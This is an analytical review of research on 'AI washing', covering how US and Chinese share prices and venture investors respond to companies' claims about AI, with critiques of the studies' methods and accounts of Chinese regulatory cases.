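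The flag is also more likely to apply to small companies, because a company of any size can avoid it by hiring a single AI specialist. If 0.4% of jobs everywhere were AI-related, a company with 100 positions would have a 67% chance of having none, while one with 5,000 would almost certainly have several. This may partly explain why the poster finds that smaller companies are more likely to engage in AI washing. Its stricter definition, which requires talk about AI followed by two full years without AI hiring, yields only 246 cases from 2016 to the middle of 2022.

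Like any measure based on staff, the flag can also apply to a company that rents its AI from a supplier, unless its managers mention that supplier on the call.

### A return that is too good to be true

According to Li's table, the shares of firms with one standard deviation more AI staff did 25 percentage points better over the following 360 days. If that were a lasting pattern, an investor with access to résumé data could have become very rich.

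The number is less extreme than it sounds, because companies rarely change their AI staffing by that much. After allowing for each company's usual level, the remaining variation is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would correspond to roughly 6.5 points, still a large effect. The estimate rises from 5 points after 180 days to 24 after 270 and then hardly moves, and there is no obvious reason why almost all of the reward should arrive in the same three months.

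The method may partly explain this result. Li compared each company with its own average over the whole sample, including years that investors had not yet seen. The same column implies that when a company's sales double, its shares return about 16 points less over the following year. That is hard to believe as a forecast, but the method could easily produce it if companies grow after their shares have done well. A similar distortion could affect the estimate for AI staff, though its direction is hard to predict.

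Luck may explain more of it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked shares by how closely their prices moved with an index of AI-related returns, and found high returns for the most exposed. One explanation it considers is that AI advanced faster than the market had expected. If so, companies that had hired AI staff before the boom would have earned a windfall that is weak evidence of what such hiring will bring in future. Li's comparisons within industries remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

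The revised estimate on the poster is 9.3% over 12 months, which is much more believable and still far larger than any estimate for talk about AI in either version.

### What professional investors do

Even if unsupported talk about AI can raise a share price, professional investors might be expected to notice that it is unsupported. Li used a language model to read fund prospectuses and identified 98 portfolios that explicitly invest in AI. An average of 0.83 of these funds held each company in the sample. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's AI staff was associated with about 0.28 more of these funds owning its shares, compared with 0.05 more for the same increase in its talk about AI.

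Talk about AI had almost exactly zero effect on AI funds when the company had no AI staff over the next year. The funds seem to have ignored unsupported talk rather than avoided the companies, although Li describes the result as a penalty. Fund managers could do this without predicting hiring, since a company with no AI staff next year usually has none now, and they can ask about its current staff.

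Li concludes that generalist funds are less discerning than AI funds because their response to unsupported talk is less statistically certain, but the estimates for the two groups look similar. Among all funds, AI talk was associated with 2.7 more holders, but only 0.3 more if the company had no AI staff afterwards. Generalist funds thus withheld about 88% of the reward when talk was unsupported, while AI funds withheld slightly more than all of it. It remains unclear who bids up the shares in the first three days, because a fund could buy before a call and sell a week later without the trade appearing in its quarterly holdings.

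### Who talks the most

The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave every company a reason to talk about AI at the same time. Li used the release to test whether managers with more to gain from a higher share price responded differently. Li measures this incentive by delta, the change in a chief executive's wealth when the share price moves by 1%. For example, an executive with $200 million in shares has a delta of about $2 million.

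After the release, companies in the top fifth by delta increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those in the bottom fifth. Their AI staff grew by only 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations more, and that difference was not statistically significant with controls included. The two groups had followed similar paths during the previous year, and the gap became clear about two quarters after the release.

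This fits the theory that managers cater to investors for personal gain, and Stein's argument about short-sighted management. But delta is measured in dollars, so the chief executives with the highest deltas tend to run big companies. Big companies may have had more to say about generative AI, and much of what they did with it involved renting models rather than hiring specialists. Li controls for size, but large companies as a group could still have reacted differently to ChatGPT. It would be better to compare executives of similar companies who happened to be paid differently.

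The poster also tests more directly whether companies talk about AI to sell overpriced shares. On earnings calls in the week before a share offering, companies sharply increased their AI talk without adding AI staff. Investors rewarded that talk about seven times as much as usual, which would be roughly 1.4% per standard deviation. At that rate, a company selling $100 million of stock would raise about $1.4 million more for each standard deviation increase in AI talk. Companies prefer to sell shares when they have good news, and some of that news may have concerned AI, so the result doesn't prove deception. Still, the timing is hard to reconcile with managers talking about AI only when they have something new to report.

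### Announcing an investment is not the same as talking

Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value*, found that share prices fell by an average of 1.77% on the day a company announced an investment in AI. They studied 119 announcements by 62 listed companies. The fall was larger for companies outside manufacturing and for those with weak information technology or low credit ratings. An earlier conference version gave the same 1.77% for 67 announcements by 42 companies. The average would be unlikely to stay the same to two decimal places after the sample had nearly doubled, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

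A fall makes sense if investors thought the money would be wasted. A company that announces an AI investment is about to spend cash on something it may not be good at, while a company that only mentions AI on an earnings call commits to nothing. The larger falls at companies with weak technology support this reading. The period also matters, because both versions of the study predate ChatGPT, and most investors then had less reason to think that an ordinary company needed AI.

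A later study by Kurter and Bhatti, economists at the University of Warwick, found almost no reaction to 138 announcements made from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large London-listed companies. Shares rose by an average of 0.114% on the day, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a typical share moves about 1.5% on an ordinary day for company-specific reasons, the average of 138 announcements has a margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points either way, so the true effect could still be as large as Li's 0.25%. The British result is much harder to reconcile with a fall of 1.77%.

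The two studies differ on which companies' shares suffer most. In the first, shares of companies with low credit ratings did worse, while in the British study, shares of those with high ratings fell significantly, as did those of early adopters. Each group had so few announcements that these patterns are at least as likely to be due to chance as to real differences between the companies.

### Annual reports and long-run value

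Basnet, Elias and colleagues (2025) looked at companies' overall valuation instead of their share price over a few days. In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, they read the business descriptions in the annual reports of 2,615 US companies from 2005 to 2018. They sorted AI mentions into "actionable" ones, which set out a detailed plan; "speculative" ones, which had no clear plan; and "irrelevant" ones, which had little to do with the company's own business. They measured the change in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets (in this study, their value in the accounts).

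Companies' Tobin's Q rose 5% in the year after they first mentioned AI. Actionable mentions led to a statistically significant rise of about 5%, while speculative and irrelevant mentions had no significant effect. The paper concludes that investors can tell real AI plans from hype.

Their numbers don't support this very well. The estimated rise was 4.7% for both actionable and irrelevant mentions. Only the actionable result was statistically significant, mainly because there were 202 actionable cases and 79 irrelevant ones. When they reweighted the sample to make the companies more comparable, irrelevant mentions had a slightly larger estimated effect, 5.1% against 4.9%. Speculative mentions did have a smaller effect, about 2%, but that estimate is based on only 92 cases.

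The evidence that the plans were real is better. After an actionable mention, companies raised their research spending by an amount equal to 3.4% of their assets, or 2.2% after allowing for earlier spending, and later registered more patents. Spending hardly changed after irrelevant mentions. A detailed plan in an annual report was a useful sign of what the company would do, unlike the talk on the earnings calls Li studied. Annual reports carry more legal risk than remarks on a call, and companies were under less pressure to mention AI before 2018.

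Basnet and colleagues found no abnormal return in the days around the filing. This may be because companies often hold their earnings call before they file the annual report, so investors may already know the plans. Or something else, such as a good year for innovative companies, may have both raised the companies' value and led them to mention AI. In *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation*, a student thesis, Kanzian and Klotzke (2026) found a similar combination in newer data on S&P 500 companies. Those that wrote more about AI had a higher Tobin's Q, but the tone of their AI statements was not linked to short-term abnormal returns.

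Basnet and colleagues also compared periods of low and high Google searches for AI terms. A new actionable mention was followed by a 14% rise in Tobin's Q when searches were low and a statistically insignificant 5% rise when they were high. Catering theory predicts the opposite, since investors should overpay for AI most when it is most fashionable. But investors also learn less from a mention when many companies are making one. The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance.

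| Study | Statement | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Talk about in-house AI on earnings calls | 2016–2024 | +0.25% over three days |
| Lui and colleagues | Announcements of AI investment | Before ChatGPT | −1.77% on the day |
| Kurter and Bhatti | Announcements of AI investment by large UK companies | 2019–2023 | +0.11% on the day, not significant |
| Basnet and colleagues | First AI mention in an annual report | 2005–2018 | No clear reaction at filing, +5% in Tobin's Q over a year |

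Differences between the companies probably matter too. Li excluded technology companies, while many of the AI mentions in the annual reports came from business equipment makers, a group that includes computer and software companies. The British sample contains only very large companies, and a single AI project is unlikely to change their share prices much.

### Results from the current boom

The most recent evidence is mixed. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, ranks companies by how prominently they mention AI on calls and compares this with their actual efforts. It reports that investors overvalue companies that talk about AI more than their efforts justify, for about three quarters. This agrees with the slow correction in Li's results. However, a ranking can label a truthful company as exaggerating because its competitors said less.

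A study of 536 companies by Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Larridin combined public signals of AI adoption with 30,861 job postings from June and July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*, none of the public signals predicted risk-adjusted share returns over the following four months. Share prices may already have reflected the signals correctly, or the signals may be unreliable. Companies' rankings by AI hiring in June and July had a correlation of only 0.54, although few companies can have changed their AI strategy in a month.

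Comparisons in the press are harder to interpret because they often include gains that came before the statement. Fortune (2025), citing FactSet, reported that shares of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025 had risen 13.9% on average since the end of 2024, against 5.7% for the others. Most of these companies held their calls in October or November, after most of that gain had occurred. Since the end of September, the average gains were only 1.0% for companies that mentioned AI and 0.3% for the others.

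A company's share price may also influence how much it talks about AI. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises a study of earnings calls in which abnormal returns predicted later increases in talk about generative AI. This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for five company characteristics, such as innovativeness. The study also linked generative AI talk to heavier trading and larger price moves around the call. These moves can be rises or falls, and analysts who hear that AI could transform a business may disagree about whether that is good news.

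Li's data could show more directly whether investors reward substance. ChatGPT answered eight questions about each passage, including whether the company gave specific evidence of its AI investment, but Li didn't use the answers to that question in the talk score. Investors can judge such evidence on the day of the call, when they can't yet see what staff the company will have next year. The case that investors overpay for words would be much stronger if vague talk raised the share price as much as specific talk, and only the gains from vague talk later disappeared.

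## Do AI concept stocks in China follow the same pattern?

AI concept stocks in China broadly follow the same pattern. Shares of companies that talk a lot about AI rise at first, and those with little investment behind the talk seem to do worse over the next six months. The evidence for the later fall comes mostly from a preprint that contradicts itself in several places, so it is weaker than its large sample suggests. Unlike in the United States, investors in China often apply the AI label themselves, sometimes to companies that deny having any AI business.

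### How concept trading works

A concept stock is a share that people trade mainly for its link to a fashionable theme, such as AI, robots or commercial space flight. Individual investors do much of the trading in mainland China, and data firms such as Wind and East Money help them follow themes by keeping lists of the shares in each one. The Chinese market therefore resembles the one in Baker and Wurgler's catering model, where many investors value a share by the group it belongs to.

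A stock's link to its theme can be very thin. *72家公司一夜集体预警* (研外之意, 2026), a column on a Chinese financial news site, reviews the notices that 72 companies published on one night in June 2026, mostly to play down their links to popular technologies. One was a ham producer with a subsidiary that owned 9% of a chip company. Another was a valve maker whose shares traders had bought because a state nuclear group had begun to mass-produce a silicon isotope.

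Daily price limits spread rallies over several days. Most shares on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen cannot rise or fall by more than 10% in a day. If news makes a share worth 50% more, its price rises by the limit for four days, to 1.10⁴ = 1.46 times its old level, and reaches the new value on the fifth. A three-day event study, from the day before the news to the day after, would record a gain of only 21%. Studies of Chinese shares therefore need longer windows, which makes their results depend more on the benchmark. The limits may also strengthen the rally, because investors easily notice a run of maximum rises but struggle to buy the shares while it lasts.

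Both exchanges also run websites where listed companies publish answers to investors' questions. Investors use them to ask about whatever theme is popular. *投资者互动与企业数字化转型言不由衷策略* (周, 2025) found that such questions led companies to talk more about digital transformation (the adoption of AI, big data and similar technologies) without a matching increase in investment. The effect was stronger when the market reacted more to such talk, as catering theory predicts, and weaker when an exchange sent inquiry letters.

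The answers can still be informative. 马, 孙 and 吕 (2024) found in *数字化转型信息互动的市场定价效应* that question-and-answer exchanges about digital transformation raised a company's valuation only if the market had undervalued it. Objective, relevant answers had this effect, but evasive ones did not.

### A hose maker with a chip company as its owner

Tianpu makes rubber hoses and seals for cars. In August 2025, it announced that the AI chip company Zhonghao Xinying planned to take it over, and investors hoped the new owner would move its chip business into Tianpu. The shares rose more than 760% between August and December, according to 金融界's *一年多提醒50余次！天普股份复牌跌停！* (2026). They rose by the daily limit 15 times in a row during this period, enough to multiply the share price by 4.2.

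Tianpu did not apply the AI label to itself, at least in its filings. *4连板”后停牌核查完成，天普股份明日复牌* (张, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had published 55 risk notices and had said it had no plans for an AI business, no AI staff and no cooperation agreement with Zhonghao Xinying. Its sales were falling and it was losing money, but its shares traded at 12.4 times its net assets, compared with 2.5 times for other car-parts makers.

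Tianpu's shares still jumped again. From November 10, they rose by the daily limit on four consecutive days, from 50.42 to 73.82 yuan, before the company suspended trading to investigate, according to 金融界's *A股罕见！四连板遭到监管特停* (2026). When trading resumed on November 19, the price fell by the limit in the morning. Even at 73.82 yuan, the shares had lost 66% since the start of the year, which implies a price of about 218 yuan then. Someone who had bought just before the takeover news had still nearly tripled their money.

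Catering theory predicts this kind of jump on a label that public records contradict, but the buyers may not all have been naive. Zhonghao Xinying said it would not use Tianpu to list on the stock market in the next 36 months, but it said only that it had no definite plans to restructure the business in the next 12. Buyers could reasonably wonder why a chip company wanted a hose maker. There were also few shares to buy, because three shareholders held 68% of the company.

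The Shanghai exchange issued a formal warning on January 5, 2026. Four days later, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) notified Tianpu of an investigation into suspected major omissions from its notices about unusual trading. So the 55 notices may have left out information that investors needed.

### How regulators respond

Chinese regulators can escalate from risk notices to inquiry letters, formal warnings, investigations and fines. *监管整治热点概念炒作 筑牢资本市场信披防线* (2026), an article in the newspaper 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), describes several cases. In one, the oil-pump maker Meihu announced on the messaging app WeChat on May 11, 2026, that it had won an order for "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots) worth 943 million yuan (about $140 million). The stock exchange sent a letter that evening. The order was actually for robot-dog parts, and 943 million yuan was an estimate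 of its maximum value. The exchange issued a formal warning to Meihu and its then chairman.

Meihu paid no reported fine, probably because it deleted the post quickly and outside trading hours. Companies that made claims about other themes did pay. The chip designer Injoinic posted and answered its own question about brain–computer interfaces, which led to fines of 8 million yuan, according to 经济参考报's *概念炒作、误导性宣传等频发 双良节能等上市公司因公众号信披违规被罚* (2026). A misleading article about commercial space flight cost the equipment maker Shuangliang and related parties 13 million yuan, which *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors* (Shi, 2026) converts to $1.9 million. By comparison, a 1% rise in the share price of a company of Tianpu's size adds about 100 million yuan to its market value.

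Milder measures can come too late. The solder maker Vital New Material repeatedly mentioned optical modules and advanced chip packaging in records of its investor meetings in the spring of 2026. Its share price rose from 53.44 to 137.57 yuan before it disclosed, in reply to the exchange, that each of these businesses brought in less than 1% of revenue. Warnings do not always stop a rally. Shares in Das Intellitech rose more than 40% after the company warned investors in May. They then fell sharply, and the controlling shareholder announced plans to sell.

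The 72 notices in June came out on the day the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to punish companies that use technology themes to promote their shares. The previous one-day record was 27. The economist Pan Helin told 经济参考报 that companies can get around this scrutiny by having apparently unconnected people post on social media. He proposed class actions, rewards for whistle-blowers and more room for hedge funds to bet against overpriced shares, the last of which would relax one of the limits to arbitrage.

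### How Wen and Guo measured talk and investment

Wen and Guo (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, which covers about 2,300 mainland companies from the start of 2018 to mid-2025, or 45,128 company-quarters. Like Li in the United States, they left out information technology companies. They also excluded financial companies and those the exchanges had marked as distressed.

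To measure AI talk, they searched company reports and investor presentations for 142 AI terms. They also gave charts and the surrounding text to Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, which is an AI system that interprets images and text together. It returned an exaggeration score near 0 if a chart showed specifics such as a model's design or measured accuracy, and near 1 if a generic picture accompanied grand claims. On 500 documents, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ones. The rhetoric index is

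AI rhetoric = keyword density × (1 + exaggeration).

Suppose two companies both have a keyword density of 0.02. One has detailed charts and an exaggeration score of 0.1, so its index is 0.022. The other has stock photographs and a score of 0.9, so its index is 0.038. A third company with a density of 0.05 and an exaggeration score of 0 has an index of 0.05, higher than both. Exaggeration can at most double the index, so the index depends heavily on how much a company writes about AI.

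The investment index combines three measures:

- the share of invention patents, which examiners check more strictly, among a company's new patents;
- additions to software, data and similar assets on the balance sheet, relative to revenue;
- the share of the wage bill that goes to technical research staff.

These figures come from audited accounts and patent records, which companies cannot easily fake, but none of them is specific to AI. A drug company with many patents and laboratory staff would score well without using AI, while companies that rent their AI would score badly, as in Li's study.

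Wen and Guo flagged a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its AI rhetoric was in the top 30% of its industry and its average investment over the next four quarters was no higher than the industry median. They flagged 12.4% of company-quarters. This rate is a poor measure of how common AI washing is, because it depends largely on the thresholds. If rhetoric and investment were unrelated, 30% × 50% = 15% of company-quarters would qualify. The actual rate is lower because companies that talk more about AI also tend to invest more.

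They describe 12.4% as close to the US rate of 10.8% that they credit to Li, but the 10.8% figure does not appear to be in Li's July 2025 draft. It is also unclear how they flagged the last quarters. The flag needs a year of later investment data, yet their table reports a value for every company-quarter through the end of the sample.

Within the same company, more talk did not predict more investment, as Li had found. Among companies that had the most trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. An increase in talk of one standard deviation in each of the previous four quarters was associated with a drop in investment of about 0.07 standard deviations.

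### What happened to the shares

In the seven days around earnings announcements, companies with one standard deviation more AI rhetoric gained about 1.26% more than the market. After 180 days, rhetoric alone made no clear difference, but companies with more investment had done better. The return associated with each additional standard deviation of rhetoric was 7.4 percentage points lower for flagged companies than for the others.

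This 7.4-point figure is not the average loss of a flagged company. For a company whose rhetoric is one standard deviation above average, the estimates imply a 180-day return of

0.3 + 1.1 − 7.4 = −6.0%

if it is flagged, and +0.3% if it isn't, relative to an unflagged company with average rhetoric. The three terms are the effects of rhetoric, of the flag and of the two combined. A flagged company that talked less would have a smaller loss.

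The study defines its event date in two ways. The methods section uses the day when the media or a regulator first identified a company as AI washing, while the results section uses earnings announcements. The tests must have used earnings announcements, because 2,300 companies could have at most 2,300 first exposures and the seven-day test has 28,450 observations. It would also be strange for a company's share price to rise when a newspaper exposed it.

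Hindsight is a more serious problem, as it was in Li's study, because a separate setback could cause both the low investment and the fall in share prices. Wen and Guo tried to address such problems by predicting each company's rhetoric from that of companies in other industries in the same province, which raised the estimated loss to 9.2 points. But this doesn't rule out a common cause, because a province's AI subsidies could affect both what local companies say and how their shares perform.

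Institutions with short holding periods bought more shares in companies that used more AI rhetoric, especially flagged companies. Long-term institutions, such as social security funds, held smaller stakes in flagged companies that used more AI rhetoric. This reduction is probably small, about 0.2 percentage points per standard deviation of rhetoric if the holdings are in percentage points. Wen and Guo attribute the long-term investors' better judgment to company visits, but their results tables include no measure of visits.

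### Fewer patents later

In industries with more AI rhetoric, companies later applied for fewer invention patents. When an industry's average rhetoric index rose by one unit, applications fell by 12.3% after one year and 15.8% after two. Wen and Guo conclude that AI washing draws money and talent away from real innovation.

One unit is a very large change for a whole industry, because it means moving the industry's average company up by a full standard deviation among individual companies. An increase of 0.2 units, which is easier to imagine, would go with a fall of about 2.5% after one year. The index compares companies only within the same quarter, so it cannot rise for all industries at once. The result therefore cannot show that the AI boom has reduced patenting in China overall.

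The cause is uncertain too. An industry running out of inventions may start talking about AI because it has little else to offer investors. The patents also cover all technologies, not just AI.

Two other checks are more persuasive. After the release of ChatGPT, companies that had already combined high rhetoric with low investment increased their rhetoric by another 0.39 standard deviations relative to others, and their investment fell by 0.22. If the original gap had been due to chance, both measures would have moved back towards the average. Flagged companies had also written unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, but showed no sign of a related business afterwards. Wen and Guo give no table for this result, but the pattern resembles that of the American companies that switched from crypto names to AI ones.

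### Announcing that a company has adopted AI

For her undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market*, Chen (2026) studied 104 announcements from February to August 2025, when many Chinese companies were adopting language models such as DeepSeek. She excluded announcements made within a week of a financial report and used two AI models and her own judgment to leave out vague ones, so the sample shows how investors treat fairly concrete claims.

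From the announcement day to the fifth trading day after it, the shares gained 4.4% on average, after adjusting for the market and for the typical returns of small and cheap companies. The median was only 0.5%. A few big winners pulled up the average, as in the US name changes. By day 20, the average gain was 2.3%, with a margin of error of about three points either way. That gain was no longer statistically different from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to be firm evidence of a reversal. Prices had started rising in the five days before the announcements, so some of the news may have leaked.

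Investors seemed to reward substance. AI products designed for a particular industry were associated with a gain about 12 percentage points larger over the first window, while general product improvements and customer service tools made no clear difference. By day 20, companies whose AI was already in use had done 12 to 15 points better than those still developing it. These estimates are rough because they come from 104 announcements and about ten variables.

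The tables show that small companies did 7 to 10 points worse than medium-sized ones in most of the tests, although the abstract reports stronger gains for small companies. If this result holds up, it suggests that investors doubted whether small companies could carry out their plans.

### Catering through digital transformation

Chinese journals have published more on "digital transformation" than on AI alone. A common method is to predict how much a company would write about the subject given its actual digital investment, and to treat anything above that as exaggeration. This identifies companies that write more than their peers, but there will always be some, even if every company is honest.

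Investors seem to overpay for companies that talk about digital transformation more than they invest in it. 黄, 杜 and colleagues (2025) found in *“多言寡行”的数字化转型披露能否被投资者识别？* that this excess talk pushed share prices above their estimated fundamental value between 2006 and 2021, partly by making investors more optimistic. Good auditors and active independent directors reduced the effect. *投资者数字化关注对企业数字化转型概念炒作的影响* found that attention from investors in general encouraged companies to exaggerate, while attention from institutions, analysts and the media restrained them.

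Exaggeration can bring rewards besides higher share prices. 李, 余 and 王 (2024), in *数字化披露*, found that companies that exaggerated in their annual reports at first received more government subsidies and media attention. Later, their performance declined and they were more likely to be penalized for their disclosures. 马, 宋 and 王 (2023), in *数字化转型信息披露的价值效应研究*, also found worse performance in both the short and the long run. Weak companies may exaggerate more, so the exaggeration may not have caused the decline.

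### Can software detect AI washing?

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, by the same team as the large preprint, describes a detector that picks out individual claims from a company's text and looks for images and video that support or contradict them. The detector then checks the claims against patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.

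In tests on data from 2024 and 2025, 89% of the cases the program flagged carried an AI-washing label, and it flagged 87% of all labelled cases. At those rates, 10,000 company-quarters with 1,240 labelled cases would produce about 1,084 correct detections, 133 false alarms and 156 misses. A simpler program that counted words flagged 59% of the labelled cases.

These results depend on the labels, which started with a rule that picked out companies with a lot of AI talk and little investment. Experts reviewed at most 8,000 company-quarters, but 10,972 received the AI-washing label, so at least 2,972 of those labels had no human check. The detector also uses much of the same evidence as the rule, so it may partly be learning to reproduce the rule.

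A second test used 1,247 company-quarters in which the CSRC had supposedly confirmed AI-related violations. That number is hard to reconcile with press reports of only a dozen or so companies in trouble over WeChat posts and investor websites in the first half of 2026, across all themes. It is also inconsistent with the reported results, in which about 19% of the detector's warnings were false alarms. There could be no false alarms if every case was a confirmed violation.

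One example shows how such a detector could go wrong. A manufacturer claimed that AI inspected products on all 12 of its production lines, but its video showed a person checking the parts that the AI had flagged. The detector treated this as a contradiction, although it is normal for a person to double-check parts flagged by AI. The company also had no AI patents or AI job advertisements, but it could have bought the system from a supplier. Start-ups with sincere but ambitious plans accounted for 41% of the false alarms.

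Companies that know how a detector works can evade it. They could replace listed AI terms with new ones, or use generative AI to draw a convincing technical diagram. They could also keep the annual report cautious and make bolder claims in videos. In 38% of the cases the detector missed, the company's images and videos matched its false claims. Companies could also post fake job advertisements or file worthless patents, though the detector measures how often others cite a patent and how specific the skills required in an advertisement are. Customers' payments would be harder to fake, but outsiders can rarely see them.

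### Comparing China with the United States

| | Li, United States | Wen and Guo, China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 721 | About 2,300 |
| First gain per standard deviation of talk | 0.25% over three days | 1.26% over seven days |
| Extra effect of talk after 180 days if investment did not follow | −0.88 points | −7.4 points |
| More investment after more talk by the same company | Almost none | None |
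| Investors who avoided or ignored unsupported talk | AI funds | Long-term institutions |

The direction is the same in both countries, but the Chinese effects are five to eight times as large. Individual investors and the difficulty of short selling in China could explain part of the gap. Differences in method could also contribute, because the Chinese study uses a longer window, defines AI talk more broadly, and flags companies for low investment rather than for having no AI staff. Nobody has yet applied the same measures to both markets.

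An American manager who talks about AI on an earnings call is mainly addressing investors, while a Chinese company that fills its annual report with technology terms may be hoping for a subsidy. If it gets one, taxpayers bear some of the cost even if the company's share price never moves.

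## How does private capital reward an AI label?

According to MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm, start-ups with an AI label were raising 15% to 50% more money than other technology companies in 2019. MMC also found that about four in ten of these start-ups showed little sign of using AI in any way that mattered to their business. Together, the findings suggest but don't establish that private investors were paying for the label whether or not it was true. In the best-known cases since then, investors in "AI" start-ups have often been misled about something other than AI.

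### The 2019 survey

MMC Ventures' *The State of AI 2019* individually reviewed the activities, focus and funding of 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries. It found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in 1,580 cases, or 56%. The share without such evidence was therefore about 44%, though it is widely quoted as 40%.

Analytics websites such as Crunchbase and CB Insights, rather than the companies themselves, had often applied the AI label, according to TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype*. The companies had not corrected it, and David Kelnar, MMC's head of research, thought that most start-ups would know how these sites classified them. Some press reports omitted the websites' role. Swarajya, for example, wrote that the companies had described themselves as "AI-focused".

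A company without material AI was not necessarily fraudulent, and might still have used some AI. Kelnar's team relied on websites, product documents and similar materials, so it could have missed AI at companies that kept their methods private. Other companies may have used AI for something minor, and many planned to develop it. The Quint noted that the report left unclear which companies, if any, were misleading customers.

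The funding premium is also hard to interpret. HEC Paris gives a range of 15% to 50% for companies "labeled as AI startups", but MMC published no separate figure for the 1,250 companies whose label it could not support. Those companies may have raised as much as the real AI companies or no more than ordinary software firms. The premium is based on a comparison of typical AI and software companies by year and funding stage, without matching them on sales or growth.

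According to MMC, AI companies raised larger rounds partly because their specialists were expensive and their products took longer to build, and partly because investors were competing for too few companies. Venture investment in young AI companies had grown 15-fold in five years, and MMC expected the premium to shrink as more AI companies appeared.

AI companies also had higher valuations, partly because they raised larger rounds. Suppose founders are willing to sell 20% of their company. If they raise $1 million, the company is worth $5 million on paper. If they raise $1.5 million because AI engineers cost more, it is worth $7.5 million. The valuation is 50% higher even though nobody has decided that AI companies are better. MMC similarly said that founders who raise a lot of money ask for a high valuation to avoid giving away too much of the company.

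### A price set by a few investors

Investors usually put a price on a start-up only when it raises money, so an AI label has to persuade a few investors at that moment. Suppose a start-up needs $3 million. If investors value it at $9 million before the deal, they will own a quarter of it afterwards. If an AI label raises that valuation to $15 million, they will own only a sixth. The founders then keep 83% of the company instead of 75%, although they receive no cash themselves.

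The most enthusiastic investors set the price. Suppose five investors value a start-up at $5 million, $6 million, $7 million, $14 million and $16 million. If they bid against each other, the price will end up a little above $14 million, although three of the five think the company is worth half that or less. In the stock market, the three sceptics could try to short the shares. In a private funding round they can only decline to invest, and nobody outside the negotiations learns that they did.

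The valuation then usually stands until the next round, which may be a year or two away, and the public tends to hear about the companies that succeed in raising more. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises an analysis by Nnamdi Iregbulem, who estimated that investors in new seed rounds (a start-up's first substantial funding) value companies at ten times the value of the median existing seed-stage company. Comparing published valuations can therefore make a fashionable group look better than it is, because the companies that nobody wanted to fund again have no new price.

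Private investors have some protection. They can ask to see the product and the accounts and to meet the engineers before they invest. They also usually receive preferred shares, which repay them before the founders if the company is sold for a low price, so a $14 million valuation doesn't mean they would pay that much for the whole company.

### Why investors skip the check

Due diligence, the checking that investors do before a deal, takes time, and in a boom a rival investor may close the deal first. Investing without checking the technology can therefore be rational.

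Suppose an investor can put $5 million into a start-up. If the start-up's AI claim is true, the investor expects an average profit of $4 million. If the claim is false, the investor loses the whole $5 million. The investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. A reliable check would take two weeks, and a rival has a 20% chance of taking the deal in the meantime.

- Without the check, the expected profit is 0.9 × $4 million − 0.1 × $5 million = $3.1 million.
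- With the check, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × $4 million = $2.88 million.

The investor does better by skipping the check until the chance of a false claim reaches about 14%. If the risk of losing the deal were only 5%, checking would be worth $320,000 more than not checking. Fear of missing out therefore lets false claims go unchecked even when investors know that some exist. It also encourages more of them, since founders who expect no checks have less reason to be honest.

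Compliance adviser Ravi de Silva told Hodge (2026, *Criminally Overhyped*) that he sees a familiar pattern of "big promises, fast funding and not enough oversight". MMC was more relaxed in 2019, when it told investors that valuations could be high and suggested they consider whether they were willing to "overpay" to get into deals. MMC was not a neutral observer, having put half of its investment over the previous two years into AI companies.

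### Fund managers have investors too

Venture capital firms mostly invest money from pension funds, university endowments and other backers, and they have to raise more every few years. In the first quarter of 2026, five US venture firms raised 73.1% of all new commitments, the next ten raised 15.4%, and all the others shared the remaining 11.5%, according to PitchBook (2026), a data company. A small firm competing for that money may find it hard to explain to backers why it has not invested in any AI companies.

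Private fund managers face a problem similar to that of Shleifer and Vishny's fund managers, whose clients judge them by recent returns. A manager who buys an overpriced AI start-up can report it at the price of the latest round, while one who stays out of AI has to defend that choice straight away. This gives managers a clear incentive to accept an AI label they doubt, but it is much less clear how often they do so for this reason.

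Firms change themes quickly. Celarier (2023), in *Money Is Pouring Into AI. Skeptics Say It’s a ‘Grift Shift.’*, reported that Andreessen Horowitz, which had once run the biggest venture fund for cryptocurrency, had launched a fund for AI start-ups. The phrase "grift shift" came from Nate Koppikar, an investor who accused companies and venture funds of moving from losing bets on crypto and technology to AI. He was betting against some AI-related shares at the time, so he stood to gain if others agreed with him. A sensible investor would also have moved money into AI in 2023, given how fast the technology has advanced since.

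### How much venture money goes to AI

AI start-ups received 64% of the world's venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, or $102 billion out of $159 billion, according to Crunchbase figures reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier but lower than in either of the two previous quarters.

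AI's share is higher in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reported that PitchBook counted $355.9 billion of AI deals there in the first half of 2026, about 86% of the total. Dominguez reports that AI made up 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in deals over the first three quarters. If PitchBook has not revised the earlier figures, AI's share in the third quarter alone was about 69%.

PitchBook's data put AI's share of global venture deal value in 2025 at more than half, SiliconANGLE reported in January 2026, but Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put it at just over a quarter.

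| Source of the count | Area and period | AI share of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | World, third quarter of 2026 | 64% |
| PitchBook | United States, first three quarters of 2026 | 82.7% |
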